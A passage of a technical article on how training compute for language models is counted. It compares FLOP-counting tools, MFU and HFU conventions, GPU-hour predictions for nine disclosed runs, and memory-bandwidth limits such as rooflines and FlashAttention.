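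They also trained three ordinary models as baselines: the original with 32 layers, one with 34 to match the new design's computation, and one with 40 to match its size. Over the first 200 billion tokens, the new design reached a clearly lower loss than the 32-layer and 34-layer models and a slightly higher loss than the 40-layer model. Comparing only models of equal size would therefore show a slight loss in quality for 15% less computation, while comparing at equal FLOP shows a clear gain. Both results are correct, but a developer short of memory might care more about the comparison at equal size.

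In the longer run, the size of the reduction also depends on how computation is counted. The full model, with 8.9 billion parameters, reached the final loss of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with 51.3% of the training tokens, a 1.95-fold reduction. Counting 34 layers of computation instead of 32 lowers the factor to about 1.8. The 6ND rule would lower it to about 1.6 because it counts all 40 layers. In separate experiments that searched for the best model size and token count at each budget, Cao and colleagues estimate a 1.74-fold reduction in computation.

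### Counting software

Researchers often use software to count FLOPs, but common tools count them differently. The profiler in DeepSpeed, a training library from Microsoft, wraps a list of PyTorch functions and records the number of operations each call should need. PyTorch's *FlopCounterMode* works at a lower level, intercepting the operators that run and applying a formula to the shapes of their inputs. NVIDIA's functions calculate the total from the model's configuration, without observing a run.

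| | DeepSpeed | PyTorch | NVIDIA (2025 code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | FLOP and multiply-adds | FLOP | FLOP |
| Backward pass | Assumes twice the forward pass | Counts it if it runs while the counter is on | Assumes twice the forward pass |
| Embedding lookup | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| Norms and activation functions | A few FLOP per entry | Zero | Zero |
| Causal mask | Ignores it | Ignores it | Depends on the model family |
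| Fused attention kernels | Counts PyTorch's own attention function | Counts kernels that have a formula | Independent of the kernel |

FLOP counters can miss the work done in a fused kernel, which is one program that performs several operations together, as FlashAttention does. DeepSpeed's profiler applies its attention formula when a model calls PyTorch's built-in attention function. A call to a kernel from a separate package bypasses the functions that DeepSpeed wraps, so the profiler records nothing for it. PyTorch's counter also counts zero FLOPs for an operator without a formula, unless the operator breaks down into others that have one, though users can supply their own formulas. *Auto-Research Arena* measures the uncompiled model, presumably because compilation can merge operations into kernels that the counter has no formula for.

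Neither tool subtracts masked pairs from its count. PyTorch's *torch.utils.flop_counter.sdpa_flop_count* takes only the shapes of the queries, keys and values, so its count is the same with or without a mask. A comment in an older copy of the source code, Android's *flop counter*, confirms that the formula doesn't account for causal attention. For the two small models above, ignoring the masks lowers the length at which Qwen starts to need more FLOPs than Gemma from about 8,000 tokens to about 6,600, so the tools would rank the models in the wrong order at lengths in between.

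The tools also differ in how they count activation recomputation. PyTorch's counter includes the repeated operations if they run while the counter is on, which gives hardware FLOP. DeepSpeed leaves them out unless the user sets a factor for them, and NVIDIA's formulas give model FLOP, which excludes them.

DeepSpeed reports both FLOP and multiply-adds, which users can confuse. For most matrix products it records two FLOP per multiply-add, but for products written in "einsum" notation it records FLOP and no multiply-adds. The description of the function that returns total FLOP also wrongly calls the result multiply-adds, so a user who trusted the description might double the result by mistake.

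NVIDIA's FLOP formulas count attention differently for different model families, even where the models compute it the same way. The formulas for Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-V3 include only the token pairs allowed by the causal mask, while those for GPT-3, Nemotron and Mixtral include every pair. For an attention core with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 8,192, the Llama formula gives 6.4 billion FLOP per token and the Mixtral formula gives 12.9 billion. A comparison between families from the two groups would include this error.

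Some of the formulas also fail for particular models. The Qwen3 formula assumes that q equals the width. For Qwen3-0.6B, where q is twice the width, it gives 4.5 billion FLOP per token at a context of 8,192, which is 30% too low. The function for feed-forward layers in hybrid models counts 6df FLOP per token for an ungated layer of feed-forward width f, but the two matrices in such a layer need 12df. Errors like these are much easier to find in public code than in a paper that reports only a total.

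### What a paper needs to state

A reader can reproduce a comparison if the paper gives:

- the dimensions of every model, including the lengths of the attention heads, the vocabulary size and whether the embedding and head share weights
- which matrices N includes, and whether the FLOP include the head, the embedding and the attention core
- the context lengths in training, the masks, and whether masked pairs count
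- how often each module runs per token, with the average if the number is random
- whether a multiply-add counts as one operation or two, and whether recomputed operations count
- the name and version of any counting software, and the operations for which it had no formula

Listing the FLOP of each part separately is more useful than choosing the best convention, because readers can then convert the total to any convention. Utpala and colleagues publish such a list, which made the head-only row in the table above possible. Cao and colleagues give the FLOP per token for each model in their scaling experiments but say only that the estimates "exclude embedding parameters", so it is unclear whether they count the output head. The head would add about 6% to the layers' matrix arithmetic in their largest model, and could add considerably more in the much smaller models used for their scaling curves.

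## How closely do operation counts predict GPU-hours?

An exact operation count is not enough to predict GPU-hours, because the conversion also depends on utilisation, which differs by a factor of about 2.5 across large disclosed runs. Some of that spread reflects real differences in speed. The rest arises because developers count different operations, divide by different peak speeds and include different hours.

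### Model FLOP and hardware FLOP utilisation

Google researchers introduced model FLOP utilisation (MFU) in their 2022 paper on PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* credits them for it. MFU compares the tokens a system processes per second with the number it could process if every chip ran at peak speed and did only the arithmetic the model requires:

MFU = (tokens per second × model FLOP per token) / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s)

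Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) uses the operations the chips execute instead. The two differ mainly because of activation recomputation. With full recomputation, the software runs the forward pass a second time, which adds two FLOP per parameter per token to the usual six:

(2 + 2 + 4) / (2 + 4) = 8/6 = 4/3

The chips therefore execute a third more FLOP. The attention core's FLOP count also rises by a third, since its forward pass is a third of its training total. HFU is then 4/3 of MFU.

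Suppose a run reaches 40% of peak without recomputation. If full recomputation leaves the hardware speed unchanged, HFU stays at 40%, MFU falls to 30%, and the run takes a third more GPU-hours. A planner who combines another developer's HFU of 40% with the 6ND rule would underestimate the GPU-hours of a run with full recomputation by a quarter.

Some older utilisation figures are HFU rather than MFU. Epoch AI lists 43% to 52% for the large-cluster experiments by Narayanan and colleagues, whose operation formula includes the repeated forward pass. The equivalent MFU is 32% to 39%. Recent pretraining runs often avoid full recomputation, as Llama 3's did at its shorter context length. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that pretraining did not need full recomputation but that reinforcement learning on long contexts did.

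### Six utilisation figures for one run

DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that 2,048 H800 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or about 1,540 tokens per second per chip. For the same run, it gives an MFU of 43.73% if the operation count includes attention between every pair of tokens and 38.94% if it includes only causal pairs.

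These figures allow a check on the attention formula. Dividing the two reported speeds, 432 and 385 trillion FLOP/s, by the tokens per second gives 280 and 250 billion FLOP per token. The higher figure counts every pair of tokens, which doubles the causal attention core, so the difference of about 30 billion should equal that core. The formula for latent attention, with 61 layers and a context of 4,096 tokens, gives 31 billion.

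The choice of peak affects MFU more than the attention convention does. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format but calculated MFU against the 16-bit peak, which is half as high. The table shows how this run's utilisation depends on both choices.

| Operations counted | Billion FLOP per token | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters | 222 | 34.6% | 17.3% |
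| With causal attention | 250 | 38.9% | 19.5% |
| With all-pairs attention | 280 | 43.7% | 21.9% |

The run mixed number formats, so neither the 8-bit nor the 16-bit peak applies to all of it. If all the multiplications by weight matrices could have run at the 8-bit peak and the attention core at the 16-bit peak, the run took about 4.6 times the minimum possible time, which is a utilisation of about 22%.

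The utilization in any cell of the table predicts the GPU-hours correctly if the planner uses the same operation count and peak in the formula, because the choices then cancel. Mixing them causes errors. For DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, combining the 6ND estimate with the published utilization of 43.73% gives 2.11 million GPU-hours, 21% below the reported 2.66 million. Also using the 8-bit peak with that percentage would halve the estimate.

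### Restarts and warm-up

MFU usually describes chips that are training steadily. Large runs also lose time when hardware fails, and developers differ in how much of that time they include.

Reflection pretrained Beam, which has 23.4 billion active parameters, on 23.8 trillion tokens with 6,144 GB300 chips. The report gives a steady MFU of 21% and an average of 18% over all executed steps. Reflection calculates MFU using six FLOP per active parameter per token and a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. The parameter count includes the output head but not the embedding, and the FLOP count excludes recomputation and the attention core. With attention masked between documents, the core was about 2% of the model FLOP in pretraining.

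The average is lower than the steady figure because the system was slow after every restart. It typically took 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal speed and 50 minutes to reach 95%. In 19 cases it crashed again before recovering.

The 18% still excludes time when no useful step ran. Reflection measures that separately as goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on steps that survive in the final model. Failure detection, reloading and work lost since the last checkpoint all reduce it. Goodput was 77% for the whole of pretraining. Putting these figures together reproduces the length of the run:

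| What the estimate includes | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| 6ND operations at the steady 21% | 1.96 million |
| Slow steps after restarts (18%) | 2.29 million |
| Lost time and lost work (77% goodput) | 2.98 million |
| 1.7 days when the cluster did other work | 3.23 million |

The last figure matches 6,144 chips for the reported 21.9 days. This suggests that the 77% refers to the 20.2 days left after subtracting the other work, although the report says goodput includes such events. Over those 20.2 days, the run achieved 13.9% of peak, a third less than its steady MFU.

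Most of the lost time was avoidable. Reflection relaunched the job for the last fifth of the steps with fixes to its monitoring and checkpointing, and goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. If goodput had been 92.3% throughout, pretraining would have needed about 500,000 fewer GPU-hours for the same number of operations.

Frequent failures need not waste this much time. Llama 3.1 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, while Beam had 103 recoveries, about one every five hours. Meta still kept more than 90% of elapsed time productive, and Erben and colleagues cite an even lower estimate of the loss, with failures reducing MFU by only 1% in the same run. The time lost per failure matters as much as the number of failures, and Reflection typically lost about an hour to each one.

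Beam's later training stages had a median MFU of 13.7% at a context of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% at 512,000. Some of this decline comes from Reflection's counting convention, which omits the attention core's operations, although they make up much more of the work at these lengths. Meta reports 38% for Llama 3.1 405B at a context of 131,072 tokens. If that figure includes causal attention over full-length documents, it would be about 23% under Reflection's convention.

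### Nine disclosed runs

Testing the formula requires runs whose developers disclosed active parameters, tokens and GPU-hours for the same stage of training. The table lists nine such runs. It estimates the operations in each run as 6ND and uses each chip's peak 16-bit throughput, which is 312 trillion FLOP/s for the A100, 989 trillion for the H100, H800, H200 and GH200, and 2,250 trillion for Beam's chips.

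| Run and chip | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP (6ND) | GPU-hours | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, H100 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.79 × 10²⁵ | 30.84 million | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, H100 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.0 million | 25.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, H100 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.46 million | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, H800 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.29 × 10²⁴ | 2.66 million | 34.6% |
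| Apertus 70B, H200 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6 million | 29.5% |
| EngGPT2, A100 | 3 billion | 2.5 trillion | 4.5 × 10²² | 250,000 | 16.0% |
| LinMix 1B, GH200 | 1 billion | 32 billion | 1.92 × 10²⁰ | 233 | 23.1% |
| LinMix 4B, GH200 | 4 billion | 80 billion | 1.92 × 10²¹ | 1,700 | 31.7% |
| Beam, GB300 | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.34 × 10²⁴ | 2.98 million | 13.9% |

The Llama hours come from Meta's model card, which gives the number of tokens only as "15T+". The Apertus figures come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments that lists disclosed runs. The EngGPT2 hours are Ciarfaglia and colleagues' total for all stages of training. Beam's hours exclude the 1.7 days of other work.

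The reported GPU-hours do not all measure the same thing. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a figure of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. Multiplying this by the 14.8 trillion training tokens gives exactly the 2.664 million hours it reports for pretraining, and the speed in the hardware paper gives 2.667 million. The published total therefore seems to be calculated from a steady speed and the number of tokens, with no allowance for interruptions. DeepSeek never had to roll the model back to an earlier state, but a two-month run on 2,048 chips would normally have some failures.

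Meta's GPU-hour total for the 405-billion-parameter model probably includes lost time. Its reported MFU at the shorter context was 41% on 16,384 chips, and 90% productive time would lower that to 37%. The more detailed total of 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Erben and colleagues cite also implies 37% utilisation. The table's utilisation figure is lower, at 34.5%, because 6ND leaves out the attention core.

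Other disclosures cannot go into the table. OpenAI published GPU-hours for gpt-oss but no token count. *Olmo 3* reports 56 days, or 1.38 million H100-hours, but this includes post-training and evaluation as well as pretraining. Some disclosures are also imprecise. Luo and colleagues had to reconstruct the GPU-hours for Meta's small MobileLLM models from stages lasting "4–5" and "1–2" days, which gave a range of 30,720 to 43,008.

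The operation count can at least show when the reported GPU-hours are too few for the reported tokens. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, adapted for South-East Asian languages, with about 200 billion tokens of continued pretraining and 1,350 H100-hours. By the 6ND rule, training on that many tokens would take more than 3,000 H100-hours even at peak speed. Either the hours cover only part of the training, or one of the figures is wrong.

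### Predicting all nine with one utilisation

The next table applies Epoch AI's suggested utilisation of 30% to every run. The ratio of predicted to reported hours is the implied utilisation divided by 30%.

| Run | Reported GPU-hours | Predicted GPU-hours | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 35.5 million | +15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 5.9 million | −16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 0.67 million | −54% |
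| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.66 million | 3.08 million | +15% |
| Apertus 70B | 6 million | 5.9 million | −2% |
| EngGPT2 | 250,000 | 134,000 | −47% |
| LinMix 1B | 233 | 180 | −23% |
| LinMix 4B | 1,700 | 1,800 | +6% |
| Beam | 2.98 million | 1.38 million | −54% |

Six of the nine predictions are within 25% of the reported hours. The other three are about half the reported hours, and underestimates are more harmful than overestimates for someone reserving chips. A different fixed value would not help much. The value that minimises the largest error, chosen with hindsight, is about 24%, and it still overestimates DeepSeek-V3 by 44% and underestimates Beam by 42%.

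Counts do much better at ranking these runs. The largest run has about 200,000 times the FLOP of the smallest, and no run with more FLOP took fewer GPU-hours than one with less. That is an easy test, because most of the runs are far apart in size. The ranking is less useful for runs of similar size. Apertus 70B and Llama 3.1 70B have the same 6ND estimate, but Llama used 17% more GPU-hours on chips with the same peak speed. Beam needed 2% more FLOP than DeepSeek-V3 and used 12% more GPU-hours, although each of its chips has 2.3 times the peak speed of DeepSeek-V3's.

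The mismatch among the three Llama models is the most surprising in the table, because they share a developer, a chip and nearly the same design. The 405-billion-parameter model needed 53 times as many operations as the 8-billion one by the 6ND estimate, but used only 21 times as many GPU-hours. Attention explains little of this gap, as it adds just 14% to the smaller model's matrix arithmetic at a context of 8,192 tokens. Meta may have tuned the largest run more carefully, or the hours for the smallest may include other work, but the model card does not give enough detail to tell.

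Estimates of GPU-hours depend on which model's utilisation they assume. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* assumes 38%, from Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B, and calculates that Qwen3-8B took 1.26 million H100-hours. At the utilisation implied for Llama 3.1 8B, the same operations would take about 3.5 million H100-hours.

A close match on a single run can also make a prediction method seem more reliable than it is. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3, against a reported total of 2.8 million, and calls the agreement "remarkably good". Together, these predictions imply a speed of 322 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 33% of the 16-bit peak. That assumption happened to suit this run, but at Beam's overall utilisation, the same operations on the same chips would take 5.9 million hours. The calculation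 also assumes that most of the training used a context of 32,000 tokens, which DeepSeek reached only after the main pretraining.

### The Joint Research Centre's comparison

Erben and colleagues, in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, say that language-model training typically reaches an MFU between 20% and 60%. Three of the nine runs fall below that range, at 13.9%, 13.9% and 16.0%. The comparison is slightly unfair because MFU often describes steady training, while the table includes all the hours. Beam's MFU during steady training is 21%, just inside the range. But the lower figure, which includes all the hours, is the relevant one for planning. Even the stated range allows a threefold difference in GPU-hours.

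Erben and colleagues also compare a parameter-based method, which estimates a run's operations from the architecture, with a hardware-based method, which estimates them from GPU time. When developers disclosed all the inputs, the two methods gave similar results. Citing earlier work, Erben and colleagues add that the estimates differ by at most a factor of two even when some inputs are guesses.

The nine runs roughly support that limit. If the hardware-based method assumes 30% utilization for every run, its estimate is 2.2 times the 6ND estimate for both Llama 3.1 8B and Beam, and 1.9 times for EngGPT2. For the other six runs, the two estimates differ by less than a third. The result for DeepSeek-V3 also depends on which peak throughput the method uses. Erben and colleagues recommend the peak for the number format used in training, or for the smallest format if there were several. Using the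 8-bit peak changes the hardware-based estimate for DeepSeek-V3 from 13% below 6ND to 73% above it.

Agreement between the methods is informative only if utilisation is measured independently of the operation count. If a developer calculates MFU from an operation count, then multiplies it by GPU-hours and peak throughput, the result will be the original count, including any errors in it.

### Why the count cannot supply the utilisation

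The operation count depends on the model and the data, but utilisation also depends on the hardware and software. Developers have substantially changed the speed of a run without changing its model FLOP.

Meta doubled the number of GPUs training Llama 3.1 405B from 8,192 to 16,384 without changing the model, the context length or the 16-million-token batch. The speed per GPU fell from 430 to 400 trillion FLOP/s because each group of GPUs had a smaller share of the batch, so each token took 7.5% more GPU-hours. Midday heat also made throughput vary by 1% to 2% over the day.

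Beam's software calculated the norms with a program that used so much of each chip that communication between chips had to wait. Reflection replaced it with a faster program that left room for communication, which cut the time per step by 10%. Norms make up only a few thousandths of a percent of a large model's operations, so nobody could have predicted this slowdown from operation counts.

In DeepSeek's timings, a training step took 19.93 seconds. Chips were idle for 2.06 of those seconds while they waited for chips that held other layers of the model. How long they wait depends on how the developers divide the model among chips and how fast the chips can move data. The optimizer update took 0.29 seconds, or 1.5% of the step, although it accounts for a far smaller share of the operations.

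### What a short pilot run adds

Developers can measure the missing number by running the real model on the real cluster for a few minutes. NVIDIA publishes such a test for Llama 3.1 405B. It runs 50 training steps and records the time per step. In the example, each step processes 252 sequences of 8,192 tokens in 12.80 seconds:

252 × 8,192 / 12.80 = 161,280 tokens per second

A trillion tokens would take about 72 days at that speed. Multiplying the days by 24 and by the number of chips gives GPU-hours.

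This estimate does not use the FLOP count. The count is necessary only for applying the result to a different model or for converting the measured speed into an MFU, which helps show whether the system is slower than it should be. NVIDIA calculates MFU using 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per sequence, or 2.65 trillion per token. That is within 1% of the all-pairs count for this model, so a causal count would give an MFU about 5% lower for the same speed.

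The time per step should come from steps late in the test, because the average over all steps includes start-up and other overheads. The 50 steps took 16 minutes and 26 seconds, an average of 19.7 seconds, compared with 12.80 seconds for a late step. Using the average would overestimate the time for a long run by 54%.

Testing a smaller model instead can be misleading. By the 6ND rule, the 4-billion-parameter run in *LinMix* needed ten times as many operations as the 1-billion-parameter run. The smaller run took 233 hours, so scaling by operations would have predicted 2,330 hours for the larger run, which took 1,700. Scaling up from Llama 3.1 8B in the same way would predict 77 million hours for the 405-billion-parameter model, 2.5 times the reported figure. The test also has to match the planned run in number of chips, batch size, number format and context length. If training uses several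 context lengths, each needs a separate test, as Beam's later stages show.

A short test also can't measure the failures that occur over weeks. Reflection's steady speed would have predicted 1.96 million GPU-hours, and pretraining took 2.98 million. The planner therefore has to add an allowance for lost time:

GPU-hours = total tokens / (steady tokens per second per chip × 3,600 × productive fraction)

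The productive fraction accounts for both slow steps after restarts and time when nothing useful ran. For Beam it was 0.66 (18/21 for slow steps × 0.77 for goodput). In the last fifth of the run, when goodput was 92.3%, it would have been about 0.79 if restarts slowed the steps by the same proportion. A developer can estimate the fraction from earlier runs on the same cluster, but a new cluster has no earlier runs.

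## When does moving data, not arithmetic, set the training time?

A chip can multiply numbers only after fetching them from memory, and in some steps of training the fetching takes longer than the arithmetic. The model's dimensions determine both the FLOP count and the minimum number of bytes to move, so a planner can calculate in advance which steps memory will slow down. The byte counts are less reliable than the FLOP counts because the number of bytes actually moved also depends on how the software divides up the work.

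### The roofline

An accelerator keeps weights and intermediate results in its main memory and copies them into much smaller, faster memory on the chip to work on them. Suppose b tokens pass through a matrix with m × n weights. In a 16-bit format each number takes two bytes, so if the chip reads the inputs and weights once and writes the outputs once,

FLOP = 2 × b × m × n

bytes = 2 × (b × m + m × n + b × n)

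Arithmetic intensity is the first number divided by the second:

intensity = 1 / (1/b + 1/m + 1/n)

The two products in the backward pass use tables of the same three sizes, so they have the same intensity. The time for any step then has a lower bound, called the roofline:

time ≥ the larger of (FLOP / peak FLOP/s) and (bytes / memory bandwidth)

How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* adds an upper bound, the sum of the data-movement time and the arithmetic time, which applies if the chip never moves data and calculates at the same time. This sum is at most twice the lower bound, which is the longer of the two times.

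Arithmetic and data movement take equal time when the arithmetic intensity equals the chip's peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth. Below that intensity, data movement takes longer and limits the training speed. The H100 figures here come from *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) and the others from SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*.

| Chip | 16-bit peak, trillion FLOP/s | Bandwidth, TB/s | Break-even, FLOP per byte |
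|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 206 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 8 | 281 |
| GB200 | 2,500 | 8 | 313 |

For a very large matrix, 1/m and 1/n are negligible and the intensity is b, so an H100 needs about 295 tokens at a time to be limited by arithmetic. Real matrices need more. In Llama 3.1 8B, a feed-forward matrix (4,096 × 14,336) needs 325 tokens and a key matrix (4,096 × 1,024) needs 461. A single training sequence of 8,192 tokens far exceeds both.

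An 8-bit format doubles the peak and therefore the break-even intensity, but it also halves the bytes, so the number of tokens hardly changes.

Memory bandwidth can limit a narrow model however many tokens it processes at once, because the intensity of a matrix product can't exceed the smallest of its three dimensions. Even with unlimited tokens, a square matrix needs a width of at least 590 to reach 295 FLOP per byte. The 63-layer model of width 256, whose FLOPs the 6ND rule undercounted by a factor of 2.8, can reach at most 128 FLOP per byte for its attention matrices and 205 for its feed-forward ones. On an H100, memory bandwidth would limit every matrix product in its layers, so training would take more GPU-hours than an estimate based on even a correct FLOP count.

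### Steps with little arithmetic

Norms, activation functions and the optimizer update do only a few operations on each number they load. The table applies the roofline to parts of Llama 3.1 8B on one H100, for a sequence of 8,192 tokens. The operation counts in the last three rows are the rough assumptions from the earlier table of steps that 6ND omits.

| Step | FLOP | Bytes | FLOP per byte | Arithmetic at peak | Memory traffic |
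|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feed-forward matrix | 962 billion | 419 MB | 2,294 | 0.97 ms | 0.13 ms |
| Key matrix | 69 billion | 92 MB | 745 | 0.07 ms | 0.03 ms |
| Gated activation | 1.2 billion | 705 MB | 1.7 | 0.001 ms | 0.21 ms |
| One norm | 0.13 billion | 134 MB | 1.0 | 0.0001 ms | 0.04 ms |
| Optimizer update, whole model | 161 billion | 225 GB | 0.7 | 0.16 ms | 67 ms |

The feed-forward product does about 7,000 times as many operations as the norm but takes only 24 times as long. The arithmetic times for the last three rows are too low, because these steps don't run on the chip's matrix units and so have a lower peak speed.

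The optimizer row assumes Adam, the usual optimizer, in the number formats that EleutherAI lists. For each parameter, Adam reads 14 bytes: a 16-bit gradient, a 32-bit copy of the weight and two 32-bit running averages. It then writes 14 bytes, which are the updated 32-bit weight and averages and a new 16-bit weight. The model's matrix arithmetic for one sequence takes 373 ms at peak speed, and updating after every sequence on every chip would add 18% to that time. Developers usually divide the update among chips. With eight chips, the update adds about 8 ms, or 2%, close to the 1.5% of step time that DeepSeek measured.

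### What the byte formulas assume

The formulas assume that the chip reads each operand once. On-chip memory is too small for that. A program for a large matrix product divides the output into tiles and loads a strip of inputs and a strip of weights for each one, so it loads the same numbers many times. For a 16-bit tile of r × c outputs, the intensity is

r × c / (r + c)

A common tile of 128 × 256 gives 85 FLOP per byte, far below the H100's break-even point. The feed-forward product above has 3,584 such tiles, and computing them all takes 11.3 GB of reads, about 61 times the size of the inputs and weights. If all of these reads came from main memory, the product would take 3.4 ms instead of 0.97 ms. In practice, a cache between main memory and the processors serves most of the repeated reads.

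No simple formula gives the cache's share. ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), from a course on supercomputing, notes that the number of bytes that reach main memory can differ greatly from the number a program requests. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) therefore calculates the time tile by tile, where the slowest of the matrix units, the cache and main memory determines how long each step takes. It also adds the time to fill the pipeline at the start and write the results at the end.

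Very small matrix products are limited instead by the fixed time the chip needs to start any kernel. *Multi-Level Modeling of Large Language Model Inference Latency and Energy* (2026) treats this as a separate regime, which the roofline model lacks.

A second assumption, in the table's activation row, is that no kernels are fused. Fused kernels can keep numbers on the chip between steps, and perfect fusion with the neighbouring matrix products would remove nearly all of the row's 705 MB. Training rarely allows this because the backward pass needs many of the intermediate values, so the chip has to write them out anyway.

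H100s and B200s also usually reach no more than 80–85% of their stated peak speed, according to How To Scale Your Model.

### A third of the time for 0.2% of the operations

In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) measured the size of the mismatch between operations and time. They profiled a layer of BERT-large, an encoder with the same kinds of matrix products as a decoder-only model, on a V100 GPU. The layer had a width of 1,024 and 16 heads, and each batch had eight sequences of 512 tokens.

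| Kind of step | Share of FLOP | Share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix products | 99.80% | 61.0% |
| Softmax and norms | 0.17% | 25.5% |
| Elementwise steps | 0.03% | 13.5% |

A floating-point operation took about 245 times as long in a softmax or norm as in a matrix product, and about 740 times as long in an elementwise step.

Ivanov and colleagues then fused as many of the small steps as they could and searched for better ways to arrange the data in memory. Fusion cut data movement by about 23%. Together, the changes reduced the time for a forward and backward pass from 9.14 ms in standard PyTorch to 7.01 ms, a speedup of 1.30 times. Full BERT training ran 1.19 times as fast. They also found that PyTorch executed more FLOP than the mathematics required, partly because some library routines for matrix products did twice the necessary work.

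They concluded that training had become memory-bound, which overstates their result, since 61% of the time still went to matrix products, which they describe as generally limited by arithmetic. The balance also depends on the model's width. Memory traffic in the small steps grows in proportion to the width, while the arithmetic in the matrices grows with its square. On the same chip and software, the small steps' share of the time would therefore fall from 39% to about 14% at a width of 4,096. Newer chips raise that share, because their arithmetic has sped up more than their memory. The break-even intensity rose from 156 to 208 on the A100, depending on its memory, to 295 on the H100.

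### Attention that does more arithmetic in less time

The attention core was the worst case. Standard attention programs wrote the full table of query-key products to main memory, read it back for the softmax, wrote the result, and read that back to average the values. In the forward pass, this moved eight bytes per head for each pair of tokens. With heads of length 64, each pair needs 256 FLOP per head, so the intensity is only 32 FLOP per byte.

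*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids storing the table in main memory. It loads a block of keys and values and works through the queries block by block. The softmax normally needs a whole row of the table at once, because it divides by the sum of the row. FlashAttention instead keeps each row's largest value and sum so far, and rescales the partial result whenever a new block changes them, so the answer is still exact. For the backward pass, it stores only those row statistics and the output, and recalculates the table.

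They timed a forward and backward pass of attention with the dimensions of GPT-2 medium on an A100, with 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP (as reported) | 66.6 billion | 75.2 billion |
| Main-memory traffic | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

The new program does 13% more arithmetic than the standard version but takes less than a fifth of the time. At the A100's memory bandwidth of 1.5 to 2.0 TB/s, just moving the standard version's data would take 20 to 27 ms.

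The absolute FLOP figures look too low. For these dimensions, the formula for the attention core gives about 825 billion FLOP if every token pair is counted, and half that with a causal mask. But even 825 billion FLOP would take only 2.6 ms at the A100's peak, so memory traffic still limits the speed of the standard version.

The speedup is smaller for a whole model than for its attention alone. Dao and colleagues trained BERT-large on 512-token sequences 15% faster than the speed record at the time, and GPT-2 on 1,024-token sequences up to three times as fast as two common libraries. They also note that many approximate attention methods had cut FLOP without saving any time, so ranking attention designs by FLOP count had given the wrong order.

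FlashAttention-style programs are now standard, and they give the attention core a high arithmetic intensity. How To Scale Your Model derives an intensity of T × g / (g + 1) for an ideal fused kernel, where T is the context length and g is the number of query heads per key-value head. At 8,192 tokens and g = 4, the intensity is about 6,550, counting all query-key pairs.

### Equal size, different shape

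Two models can have the same parameter and FLOP counts and still run at different speeds. In *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware*, Anthony, Hatef and colleagues (2024) examined a 2.7-billion-parameter model shape from the GPT-3 paper that at least four later model families copied. It has a width of 2,560 and 32 heads, so each head has length 80. The A100's matrix units work best when dimensions are multiples of 64. Changing to 20 heads of length 128, a multiple of 64, leaves the size of every weight matrix and the attention core's FLOP count unchanged.

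With a better shape, the measured throughput of a single layer was 18% higher, which means 15% fewer GPU-hours for the same FLOP. The paper's text recommends 20 heads, but its results chart lists variants with 40 and 64, so it is unclear which head count gave this figure. The largest gain across all the paper's comparisons of models with similar parameter counts was 39%.

Part of the loss comes from dividing work into whole units. If a matrix doesn't fill its last tile, the chip computes the whole tile and discards the excess. The A100 has 108 processors, so 108 tiles take one round, but 109 take two, and the second round leaves 107 processors idle. Anthony and colleagues cite Andrej Karpathy, who sped up a small GPT by about 25% by enlarging its vocabulary from 50,257 to 50,304, a multiple of 64, even though this slightly increased the FLOP count.

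Some model designs already follow part of this advice. For a model of width 4,096, a gated feed-forward block of width 8d/3 would be 10,923 wide, but Llama 2 7B uses 11,008, which is a multiple of 128. The advice about head length matters less with FlashAttention-2. When Anthony and colleagues used it, attention speed followed the roofline, and a large model width was enough to make it fast. They also warn that using fewer heads to gain speed may lower accuracy.

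### Newer chips

On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, the tightest limit on attention speed is now on the chip itself. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) gives cycle estimates from the model behind FlashAttention-4, the version of FlashAttention for these chips. A forward tile of 256 queries and 128 keys, with heads of length 128, needs 2,048 cycles for its two matrix products and another 2,048 for the exponentials in the softmax, although the products involve 512 times as many operations. The program can avoid this extra time only by running the exponentials at the same time as the matrix products. In the backward pass, on-chip memory traffic takes 2,688 cycles and the five matrix products take 2,560. Storing some partial results in 16 bits instead of 32 lowers the memory time to 2,432 cycles, slightly less than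 the matrix products take.

These figures come from a cycle model, but a profile of the tuned forward kernel supports them. In that profile, removing all the remaining idle time in the matrix units would make the kernel only 3.7% faster.

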